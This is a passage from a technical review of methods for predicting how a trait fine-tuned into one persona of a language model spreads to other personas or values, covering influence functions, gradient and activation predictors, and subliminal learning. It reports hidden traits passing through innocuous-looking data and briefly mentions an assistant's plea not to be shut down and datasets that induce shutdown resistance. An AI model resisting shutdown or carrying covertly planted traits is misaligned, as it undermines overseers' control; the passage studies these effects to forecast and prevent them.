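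Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization*, argue that affinities change so much that even an average over training can miss how tasks are related. Their method re-estimates affinities and regroups the tasks while the network trains, so it can improve a run in progress but can't forecast the result beforehand. A short trial run is a possible compromise. In the small network, Standley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the losses after one pass through a fifth of the data and the final losses. A lab could similarly train the source persona briefly, measure the other personas and extrapolate, although the prediction would then require some training.

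The ranking of partner tasks after one step can reverse over a full run. Fifty and colleagues note that it is easy to construct cases where the partner with the higher affinity gives the worse result. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each task's loss is the squared distance between the weight and the task's ideal value. The ideal values are 1 for task a, 5 for task b and 1.2 for task c, and the learning rate is 0.05.

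| Partner | Loss of a after one step on the partner | Affinity for a | Loss of a after full joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Task a's loss starts at 1. A step on b moves the weight much further in the right direction than a step on c, so b has the higher affinity. But full joint training moves the weight to the midpoint of the two tasks' ideal values, which is 3 with b and 1.1 with c. Fifty and colleagues prove that the partner with the higher affinity is better for a single step, under conditions that include gradients of equal length. The example doesn't meet that last condition, because b's gradient is about four times as long as c's. Jeong and Yoon's theorem linking higher affinity to better-aligned gradients also assumes a very small step.

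Training on b alone is more like inheritance, and the reversal is larger. The first step cuts a's loss by three-quarters, but by the end of the run the weight has reached 5 and a's loss has risen to 16. Many persona experiments stop much closer to the end of such a run than to its first step.

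## Gradient-based predictors for language models

Persona vectors approximate only one of the two factors in gradient alignment, so an obvious improvement is to compute the gradients themselves. The tools for this come from training data attribution, which tries to find the training examples responsible for a model's response. Attribution and inheritance prediction use the same inner product of gradients, but attribution compares many training examples by their effect on one response, while inheritance prediction compares many personas by how one set of training examples affects them.

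### From influence functions to LESS

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied an older technique from statistics to neural networks. An influence function estimates how a test answer's probability would change if researchers gave one training example slightly more weight and retrained the model until it stopped improving. The estimated rise in log-probability is proportional to

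∇ln p(test) · H⁻¹ ∇ln p(train)

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives less weight to changes that would make the model worse on its other training examples. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effect of removing examples and retraining.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of language models. H is also enormous, with about 18 quadrillion entries for an adapter with 135 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated H efficiently enough to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. But they warn that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks, and they expect these functions to miss large reorganisations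 of a model during training.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided H altogether. Their method, TracIn, adds up the first-order effects of the training steps that used an example. Replaying every step is impractical, so in practice it uses a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

TracIn(train, test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ln p(test) · ∇ln p(train), with gradients taken at checkpoint i

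This is the one-step formula for personas, summed over a training run. It requires one gradient per example per checkpoint. In a small digit classifier, the first-order estimates for individual steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. However, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which the 2022 survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes as unrealistic.

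In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted TracIn to fine-tuning with Adam, to pick from about 270,000 training examples the 5% that would most improve a model on a given benchmark. In a warm-up stage, they trained a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the data and saved four checkpoints. They computed each example's gradient at each checkpoint, compressed it, and ranked the examples by how similar their gradients were to those of a few benchmark questions. Llama-2-7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher on three benchmarks when trained on the chosen 5% than when trained on a random 5%. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU.

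### Building a predictor for personas

These methods can be combined to predict how training flattery into a tutor would affect other personas:

1. Fine-tune an adapter briefly on ordinary answers under a mixture of system prompts, and save a few checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, put the tutor's prompt before each flattering training example and average the gradients of ln p(answer). This is the source gradient.
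3. Convert the source gradient into the step that Adam would take. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and of its square, v, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. The warm-up supplies the starting values of m and v.
4. For each target persona, put its prompt before new user messages and take the gradient of ln p(flattering answer) − ln p(neutral answer). Subtracting the neutral answer cancels much of what any answer in the same format would contribute.
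5. Multiply all these vectors by the same random matrix, which shortens them while roughly preserving their inner products.
6. Take the inner product of the Adam step with each target's gradient, multiply by the learning rate and sum over the checkpoints. A higher score predicts a larger shift towards flattery.

None of the studies covered here has tested whether a gradient-based predictor can tell which personas will inherit a behaviour trained into another. The evidence comes from using these predictors to choose training data and to predict changes in a model's values.

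Projecting gradients to fewer dimensions matters less for personas than for data selection. Xia and colleagues reduced each gradient from 135 million numbers to 8,192, which cut their storage from nearly 300 terabytes to 17.7 gigabytes. Projecting to that size typically changes a cosine by about 0.01, which could misorder weakly aligned personas. But sixteen personas need only one average target gradient each per checkpoint. Storing these in full at four checkpoints would take about 17 gigabytes, so a lab could skip the projection.

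Correcting for Adam has a modest effect. In one comparison by Xia and colleagues, training on data chosen with the full correction gave an average benchmark score of 50.5, compared with 49.7 for plain gradients. Using only the sign of each weight's gradient, which approximates Adam's earliest steps, gave 47.8.

### Using a trait vector as the target

The gradient of a flattering answer reflects everything in the answer, not only the flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and remarks about identity checks and privacy. Influence functions linked this answer mainly to training data on generic subjects such as legal terms and tax relief.

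Concept Influence replaces the answer's log-probability with the strength of the trait in the model's activations:

∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ ∇ln p(train)

Here v is a trait vector and a is the activation at one layer while the model processes the test answer. For the revenge answer, this version selected training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by estimated effect on evil or sycophancy, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained the model and had a judge score the trait. For both traits, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than influence functions. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples ranked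 most harmful could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset.

They also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. Projection Difference measures how much further the training answer's activations lie along the trait vector than those of the model's own answer. Vector Filter uses the training answer alone. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
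| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods don't include approximating H. Concept Influence is more accurate than influence functions but no faster.

The shortcuts were often good enough. Projection Difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen after training on opinions or medical advice. Vector Filter did best on a set of human-written conversations. Training on the 5% it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as training on everything, but lowered the evil score from 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. However, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training data was about maths and the test was about evil. Gradients seem worth computing mainly when the training data looks very different from the test, and the same may hold for personas far from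 the source.

Kowal and colleagues took the test answers from the model after fine-tuning, so the gradient methods, as run, used information that isn't available for a forecast before training. A forecaster would have to write the trait-showing answers or obtain them by prompting. The experiments also ranked training examples, and a method that does this well may not rank target personas well.

### Gradients of activations instead of weights

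In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) use a much smaller gradient, with a few thousand numbers instead of millions. For each training example, they compute how the activations at a chosen layer would have to change to make the training answer more likely. They average these vectors over the dataset and take the inner product of the average with a vector for each value, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. The values with the highest inner products should rise most.

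Kowal and colleagues show how a score of this kind follows from Concept Influence. Without H, the score is

v · M ∇ₐ ln p(train)

where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to activations, and M is a matrix that describes how a weight change made for the training text alters activations on the test text. Replacing M with the identity matrix leaves v · ∇ₐ ln p(train), which is far cheaper to compute.

This simplification removes M, which matters most for personas because it is the only part of the formula that depends on the target persona's prompt. Without it, every target gets the same score for a given trait vector. The method can still rank traits, but to rank personas it would need a separate trait vector for each one. Even then, it would not measure how well a weight change made under the tutor's prompt carries over to the pirate's.

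Sun and colleagues tested their method on 265 values in models trained either on example answers or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They compared it with activation differences and text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning produced by a separate model. Most combinations of method and model predicted better than chance. Activation differences gave the most consistent results, so the experiment showed no general advantage for gradients. The researchers describe their overall results as "somewhat inconclusive".

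Much of the success may come from a single trait, the model's general willingness to refuse requests, because many values rise or fall with it. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short workshop paper by the same researchers, used activation differences to predict how DPO would change one model's values, with a rank correlation of 0.741. The researchers concluded that the method was probably just detecting that the model would refuse less.

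Liu and colleagues adapted the gradient version to predict how training one value affects another. They averaged the activation gradients of the DPO loss over pairs of answers that support or oppose a value, then took the cosine between the averages for two values. They used the layer where trait vectors steered the model best, which may not be the best layer for gradients.

### Length, noise and timing

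Xia and colleagues also ran versions of LESS with parts missing, which show how easily a gradient predictor can fail. These are Llama-2-7B's average scores on the three benchmarks after training on 5% of the data, chosen in different ways:

| How the data was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| Similar activations at the final layer | 42.8 |
| Gradients without warm-up | 46.2 |
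| Gradients compared by inner product, not cosine | 45.7 |
| Gradients from one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Full LESS, four checkpoints | 49.3 |

The inner product failed because it favoured short answers, averaging 11 to 20 tokens compared with 105 for a random selection. An example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel, so long answers tend to have small gradients. Cosines fixed this but, as in the toy model, they ignore how strongly each persona responds to training. Using the same test answers for every persona would remove differences in answer length without requiring cosines, but a pirate persona, for example, may flatter in quite different words from the shared answers.

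Wording can also dominate the scores. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an assistant's plea not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts only shared short strings of words with the plea, while for a model with 52 billion, the top texts shared its theme of wanting to survive. Gradients from a small model may therefore reflect shared phrases more than shared character. Subtracting the gradient of a neutral answer of similar length and style should help, but only to the extent that the two answers differ solely in the trait.

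Gradients from single examples are noisy, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn overestimates the influence of outliers with very large gradients. Averaging reduces ordinary noise well. If each example's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true average and the errors are independent, the mean of 100 gradients has a cosine of about 0.71 with it, and the mean of 1,000 about 0.95. Averaging suits inheritance prediction better than attribution to single examples because inheritance concerns whole datasets. Sun and colleagues got similar predictions from 1% of each dataset.

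The most serious problem for forecasts is when the gradients are computed. Without warm-up, selecting data by gradients was no better than selecting it at random. That version also lacked the correction for Adam, but the correction added less than a point elsewhere, so most of the loss probably came from using gradients at the starting weights. Xia and colleagues infer that gradients change substantially at the start of fine-tuning and much less later. Warming up on 5% of the data gave most of the benefit of warming up on all of it (49.3 against 50.5).

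A lab could run one warm-up on neutral answers and reuse it for every source persona, which would take much less compute than a full training run for each. The warm-up should get the model past the stage where it mainly learns the format of the examples, but it wouldn't capture how learning the trait itself changes the gradients.

Those later changes can matter a lot. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a set of preference pairs and another copy on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The original pairs made the model less safe and the swapped pairs made it safer, but the swapped pairs changed its values more. A first-order predictor would predict equal and opposite effects, because swapping the answers reverses the gradient at the starting weights.

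## Overlap in data and descriptions

Computing activations or gradients requires a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their main models. The predictors that take the least compute compare texts instead, so anyone who can read the persona descriptions or collect a few hundred responses can use them.

### Comparing personas as texts

One possible predictor is the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the descriptions in two personas' system prompts.

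Counting shared keywords is a cruder way to compare descriptions than using an embedder. "A patient tutor who praises students" and "a harsh tutor who criticises students" share two of their six distinct content words, while "a kind coach who encourages beginners" shares none with either. A keyword count would therefore rank the harsh tutor as more likely than the coach to inherit flattery trained into the patient tutor, which is probably wrong. An embedder should do better, though shared subject matter can also inflate its similarity scores.

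Researchers can also compare what the personas write by asking the tutor and the nurse the same questions, embedding the answers and averaging the embeddings for each persona. Answers to the same question resemble each other whoever gives them, so subtracting the embeddings of the default persona's answers first helps. Liu and colleagues did something similar for values, averaging the difference between embedded responses that support a value and those that oppose it. This predicted spread between values better than embedding the values' descriptions, which was almost useless.

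All these measures assume that texts with similar meanings have similar effects on the model's weights. But an embedder gives two descriptions the same similarity score whether the model being trained is Qwen or Llama, so the score cannot reflect any difference in how the two models learn from them.

Comparing only the training answers can't work for some questions. Zhao and colleagues used the same examples of a behaviour under every system prompt, so this comparison would miss all the differences in spread that they found.

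### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Comparing texts also assumes that the training text shows the trait. In 2025, Cloud and others found that a model can pick up a trait from text that doesn't show it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the lists without the owl prompt. The student developed a preference for owls, an effect they called subliminal learning.

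Here the trait passes from one model to another through data, not from one persona to another through shared weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. They measured how much the trait prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average:

v = average over prompts of [activation with the trait prompt − activation with a neutral prompt]

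The vector v is the owl-loving persona's vector minus a neutral persona's. Adding v to an ordinary model's activations makes it favour owls, but it also changes which digits the model favours, in ways specific to that model. The student is trained only on the digits, but one way to reproduce them is to learn v, which would also make the student favour owls.

The experiments mostly support this. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student, even with the trait prompt in place. When they dropped the prompt and added v instead, the trait passed. Fine-tuning shifted the student's own activations in a closely aligned direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. Part of the effect remains unexplained, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector accounts for all of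 it.

Their account also gives researchers a test to run before training. For 16 animals, they added v to the untrained model and measured how often it named the animal as its favourite. This frequency predicted how strongly the student would acquire the preference, with a correlation of 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding v had no effect and the preference didn't transfer at all.

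Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model, but can occur when they don't. The original experiments had suggested that a shared starting model was required. They trained thousands of small Pythia models on number lists. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and their median rise was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

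Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. The preference can therefore change how often certain numbers appear, which simple counting would detect. But the counts don't reveal whether the preference is for owls or wolves, because the link between the numbers and the animal exists only inside the model.

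Subliminal learning shows that a trait can spread through text with no visible relation to it, so a lab can't declare a dataset safe just because it contains no trace of flattery. The result doesn't show that overlap is uninformative, because the researchers deliberately filtered out every visible link to the trait, and ordinary training data rarely lacks such links.

### Running the data through the model first

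Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict hidden effects of this kind without training. Their method does look inside the model, so it isn't a pure comparison of texts. They run each training example through the untrained model, record the activation at the last token, and average over the dataset to get a vector h for each layer. They then ask the untrained model test questions while adding h to its activations:

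new activation = activation + α·h

Here α sets the strength. If the model starts to name pandas as its favourite animal, this predicts that training on the data would have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues used datasets that teachers had written while under instructions to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the UK. These are the rates at which Qwen3-14B named each as its favourite:

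| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast predicted the direction of change correctly in three cases but was poor at predicting its size. It predicted rises of 12.4 points for pandas and 12.6 for Reagan, but the actual rises were 16.6 and 89 points. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted a rate of 23.2% for pandas, but training produced 63.4%. On a dataset of harmless instructions, though, it predicted a rise in unsafe answers almost three times as large as the actual one.

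In the New York case, the method may have captured the effect of the bias and missed only the general drift caused by fine-tuning. Training on ordinary data, as a control, also cut the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%, and training on the biased data left it slightly higher than that.

The size of the forecast also depends heavily on α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which in practice came from the highest value that left the model coherent. For Reagan, the forecast rose until α was about 2, then fell as the output turned into gibberish. The α at which the model becomes incoherent therefore limits the size of the forecast, regardless of what effect training on the data would have.

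Wang and colleagues compared their method with a keyword search and with GPT-4o, which they told to look for hidden signals. Neither detected anything in any of the four datasets. But Wang and colleagues had already screened the data for keywords and related meanings, so these results mostly confirm that the screening worked and are weak evidence about how text-based predictors would do on unscreened data.

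To adapt the method to personas, a lab could compute h from the tutor's training examples, then add it under the nurse's prompt and the pirate's prompt in turn. Each target would get its own forecast, expressed as a rate, which a comparison of descriptions can't provide.

### What a reader can predict from the data

Two studies tested how much a careful reader can predict from training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a particular failure, such as sycophancy or deception, clearly more common. They scored forecasts by how often a case where the failure increased got a higher forecast than a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

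Leading models that read 100 training examples and gave a direct answer scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues reached 0.80 by splitting up the task. An AI auditor searched the dataset and reported how it might corrupt a model, and a second step rated how coherently the data pushed towards each failure. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how often the failure had appeared in other training runs and how often the target model already showed it. The test used models and datasets that the formula had not been fitted to.

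The formula relied mainly on the highest rating a dataset received for any failure, so it worked largely by detecting generally corrupting data and less by matching data to a particular failure. In the inheritance matrix, that is more like predicting a row's average than the order of its cells. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in conversation.

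Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, made the task harder by using datasets that look like ordinary training data. Machine learning researchers read examples from 64 of them and chose which of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, each dataset would produce. Many datasets produced several of the behaviours, so a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and a leading AI model was right 86% of the time.

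The AI's score somewhat overstates its ability. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause. Always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers' score. But when only the intended behaviour counted, the AI was right 57% of the time, against 12.5% by chance and 21% for the researchers. The text evidently contains information that helps predict the behaviour, even when people can't find it.

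Ye and colleagues also found that 72% of their 6,575 datasets had the intended effect on all five other models they tried, which supports predicting from the data alone, at least for these behaviours. But the share was only 53% among datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors had identified, so the effects that are hardest to see in the text seem to depend more on the particular model.

### A hidden preference under another prompt

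None of these forecasts concerns different personas of one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, come closer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher under one system prompt, then asked for its favourite animal under others. One prompt was "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Another replaced Qwen and Alibaba Cloud with ChatGPT and OpenAI, and a third was empty. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves, with adapters of rank 32:

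| Trained under | Tested under Qwen | Tested under ChatGPT | Tested under empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each column, the two rates from training under a different prompt are almost equal. They probably reflect how often the column's prompt produces wolves anyway, in which case the untrained prompts inherited almost nothing.

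Description similarity predicts this result poorly. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts share seven of their twelve distinct words and describe the same helpful assistant, so either a keyword count or an embedder would predict substantial inheritance. The model had instead learned to associate the preference with a name. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little.

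Visible traits may behave differently, since the goblins in Zhao and colleagues' work did spread from a helpful-assistant prompt. The hidden preference is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it weakened at high adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a much smaller model.

So transfer between models is an imperfect guide to transfer between personas. Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share the same initial weights, as all of a model's personas do, but Nief and colleagues' results show that shared initial weights aren't enough. Transfer between models is more useful as evidence that the source of training data matters. If a lab prompts a model to play the tutor and trains on its answers, those answers may carry other traits of the tutor persona that no reader would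 notice.

Tang and colleagues tested transfer between copies of Pythia saved at different points in its original training. Some copies were good teachers but poor students, and others the reverse. They could account for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer by multiplying one number for the teacher by one for the student, with a correction for how close together the two copies were in training. If personas behaved this way, a lab could measure a few rows and columns of the inheritance matrix and estimate the rest.

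### Style and identity

A project in August 2026 separated the style of a text from the identity of its writer. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 requests while imitating one of the others, without naming any model. The researchers fine-tuned three other models on these answers, in 36 combinations, and then asked the fine-tuned models which model they were.

The students picked up the imitated style. A classifier trained to tell the three writers apart scored their writing 10.6 percentage points closer to the imitated model than the writing of students trained on the writer's normal answers. But their claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They still claimed to belong to the actual writer's family 17.7 points more often than students trained on human-written answers did. Some of that gap may not come from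 the writer, because training on human answers made students less likely to keep their existing identity.

Style similarity therefore predicted which style the students would adopt but not which model they would claim to be. The same could happen with personas. If a model plays a pirate to produce training data, the data may pass on both the pirate's way of talking and habits the model has in every role. The evidence for this is thin because most combinations had only one training run, and what a model calls itself may be only weakly related to how it behaves. The pattern also had an exception, as DeepSeek-V3.1's claims about which model it was shifted 28 points from Gemini towards Claude when Gemini was instructed to imitate Claude.

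## Comparing the predictors on the same data

Each kind of predictor has so far been tested on different models and traits, with a different measure of success, so their scores are of little use for judging which works best. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published the closest thing to a direct comparison, scoring five predictors on the same training runs. The runs differ in the trait the model learns but always use the default persona.

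### Scoring the spread between values

The traits are 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or avoiding padding. Liu and colleagues trained four base models, two with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two with 30 to 32 billion, on one value at a time, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For supervised fine-tuning, another model wrote 5,000 example conversations per value. For DPO, they sorted answer pairs from six public preference datasets and gave each of 49 values its own 4,000 pairs. This produced eight matrices, each with 49 trained values as rows and 66 measured values as columns.

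To measure a value, they used scenarios in which supporting it means neglecting another one, and a judge rated which of the two the response favoured. From these ratings they computed the model's adherence to each value, a, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a cell is

(a after − a before) / (1 − a before), if adherence rises

(a after − a before) / (a before), if it falls

Suppose training on honest feedback raises a model's adherence to resisting crowd opinion from 0.60 to 0.70. That is a quarter of the possible rise, so the score is 0.25. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is a quarter of the starting adherence, so it scores −0.25. The second line prevents extreme scores, since under the first line alone, a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 would score −4 instead of −0.21.

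The choice of scale, which can reverse a ranking of personas, made little difference here. For Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from raw differences and from two other versions of the score. All three new matrices had rank correlations of at least 0.96 with the original.

In the same matrix, the average score was 0.33 for the trained value and 0.18 for the others, so training on almost any value raised most values somewhat. But the lowest score was −0.79. A useful predictor has to explain why individual scores differ from this general rise.

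### Five predictors and their scores

Each predictor represents a value as a single vector and predicts the spread between two values from the cosine of their vectors.

| Predictor | What the vector represents |
|---|---|
| Description embeddings | The text that defines the value |
| Response embeddings | The difference in meaning between responses that support and oppose the value |
| Trait vectors (called "PERSONA" in the paper) | The difference in the model's activations between those responses |
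| Activation gradients | How activations would have to change to make supporting responses more likely |
| Weight differences | How fine-tuning towards the value changes the weights |

For the trait vectors, Liu and colleagues used system prompts to make the untrained model support or oppose a value, and collected up to 1,000 responses of each kind. Only the weight differences require fine-tuning.

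The two strongest predictors, trait vectors and activation gradients, reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured matrices, compared with 0.05 for description embeddings. Using the model's activations therefore helped a lot. But for roughly normal data, a rank correlation of 0.45 means that even the best methods would put two randomly chosen cells in the right order only about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for description embeddings.

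Descriptions may have predicted so poorly because values on the same subject can conflict. For example, one of the 66 values is to help with reasonable requests instead of refusing over unlikely harms, and another is to default to caution in unclear situations. An embedder may well place their descriptions close together because both concern risk, yet training a model on one value could easily weaken the other.

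Trait vectors also did better on a second task. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then put a response that violated one of the values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to its trained values. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar trait vectors returned more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between descriptions was only 0.12, which was not significant. With 64 models, the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

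An earlier pilot, described in *may research note*, found a similar pattern with nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies. Trait vectors had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the spread between prohibitions, and predicted this spread better than sentence embeddings did. The pilot had only 72 cells, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.51 even if the cells were independent.

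### Using the actual training data

The trait vectors and gradients were computed from generic example responses for each value, not from the data the models later trained on. For the DPO runs on the two smaller models, Liu and colleagues also computed both from the actual preference pairs. The trait vectors then predicted slightly but not significantly better, and the gradients predicted significantly worse.

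They attribute this to the sharper contrast between the generic responses. A pair from a public dataset may differ in length, accuracy and tone as well as in the value it is meant to teach. The test also used real pairs for both sides of the comparison. In the first-order formula, the real training data belongs only on the source's side, where those incidental differences also affect the weights. The target's side should use the cleanest available measure of the trait. The poor result for gradients therefore doesn't show that a gradient of the real training data is useless when paired with a clean measure of the trait on the target's side.

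For the supervised runs, activations from the untrained base model, recorded on its own responses, predicted better on average than those from a version already trained to follow instructions. Those runs started from the base model, so a lab that wants to forecast a run should probably measure activations in the exact model it is about to train. The choice of layer seems to matter less, since the similarities between trait vectors were much the same at every layer Liu and colleagues tried except Qwen's final one.

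### One-way inheritance and the symmetry ceiling

A cosine is the same in both directions, so it must predict equal inheritance from tutor to pirate and from pirate to tutor. If training the tutor raises the pirate's flattery by 30 points, but training the pirate raises the tutor's by only 10, the best compromise is to predict 20 for both, which is wrong by 10 points each time.

On the value matrices, a symmetric predictor could score at most 0.89. Symmetry therefore lowers the score by at most 0.11, while the best predictor fell 0.44 short of that maximum. Most of what the cosines missed is the same in both directions, so a better similarity measure could in principle capture it.

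A symmetric predictor could lose much more accuracy with personas. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit, it spread widely from the helpful assistant but hardly at all from the playful mentor and two other personas. If these averages hold for individual pairs, the habit spreads much more from the assistant to the mentor than from the mentor to the assistant. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it could not predict that difference.

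A predictor can still use cosines if it describes the source and the target differently. For example, the cosine between the tutor's training gradient and a trait vector extracted under the pirate's prompt can differ from the cosine for the reverse pair. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) provides a little evidence that this can work. It studies a defence that adds a trait vector to the activations during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't acquire the trait. Cosines between gradients and trait vectors, computed before fine-tuning, suggested that the vector for evil would defend against both evil and sycophancy, but that protection would not be equal in the two directions. The trained models showed this asymmetry. The result covers only two traits, so it shows that such a predictor can detect an asymmetry, but not how often it would be right.

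### Predicting one model from another

None of the five predictors predicted nearly as well as another model's matrix. Matrices from different models trained by the same method had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69, even within a single model. Some of that gap may come from the data, because the two methods used different examples, while models trained by the same method used the same ones.

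This agreement also rules out noise as the main reason trait vectors reached only 0.45, since two very noisy matrices couldn't agree so closely. The pilot was noisier. Repeating it on different splits of the same data gave a correlation of 0.8, roughly the most any predictor could have achieved there. Training a different model on the same prohibitions gave a correlation of about 0.63.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that other models are a strong baseline for predicting behaviour in general. They asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their own behaviour. The average measured behaviour of the other models reached 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the part of a behaviour that is specific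 to one model as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. Applied loosely to the value matrices, with r between 0.87 and 0.94 and no noise at all (c = 1), this gives between 12% and 24%. Any noise would make the share smaller.

For values, a lab could measure the whole matrix on a small model and use it to forecast the matrix of a large model trained in the same way. The DPO matrices of the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models had a correlation of 0.93. Zhao and colleagues trained two models under the same set of system prompts, so their data could show whether persona matrices are as strongly correlated between models.

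### From values to personas

The predictors would probably rank in the same order on personas, though this is an inference rather than a finding. One reason is that both kinds of spread come from shared weights. The measurements are also more alike than they look, because Liu and colleagues elicited each value with a system prompt that made the model strongly committed to it, which amounts to giving the model a simple character. Raw persona vectors also carry some information about inheritance, as the correlation with narrowness in Zhao and colleagues' 120 runs shows.

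There are also good reasons to doubt that the results for values carry over to personas. Each value had its own training data, but two source personas may share the same training answers, and a predictor that uses only the answers can't distinguish them. Descriptions might also predict better for personas than for values, because "nurse" and "pirate" differ much more plainly than two rules about when to add a warning, and because pairs that share a subject but have opposite effects on each other may be rarer among personas.

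The two matrices may also differ in structure. Much of the spread between values could come from one factor, such as willingness to refuse, which *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found behind many value changes. In that study, keeping only the leading components of the value vectors sometimes predicted slightly better than using the full vectors. If personas instead differ mainly in how close they are to the default, a predictor's success at detecting refusal is weak evidence that it will work for personas.

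The advantage of activations over descriptions seems the part of the ranking most likely to carry over, because descriptions contain no information about the particular model. The order of trait vectors and gradients is much less certain, because this test used the simplified gradients that ignore the target persona's prompt.

### High scores without skill within rows

Liu and colleagues pool the cells from all rows to compute their scores. This can mislead someone who wants to know which personas will inherit a trait from one source, as the invented matrix below shows. Each cell gives the actual rise, then the predicted rise, in percentage points.

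| Source | Clerk | Nurse | Poet | Pirate | Rank correlation within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 52 / 47 | 48 / 41 | 44 / 51 | 40 / 45 | 0 |
| Coach | 32 / 27 | 28 / 21 | 24 / 31 | 20 / 25 | 0 |
| Smuggler | 2 / 5 | 4 / 9 | 6 / 3 | 8 / 7 | 0 |

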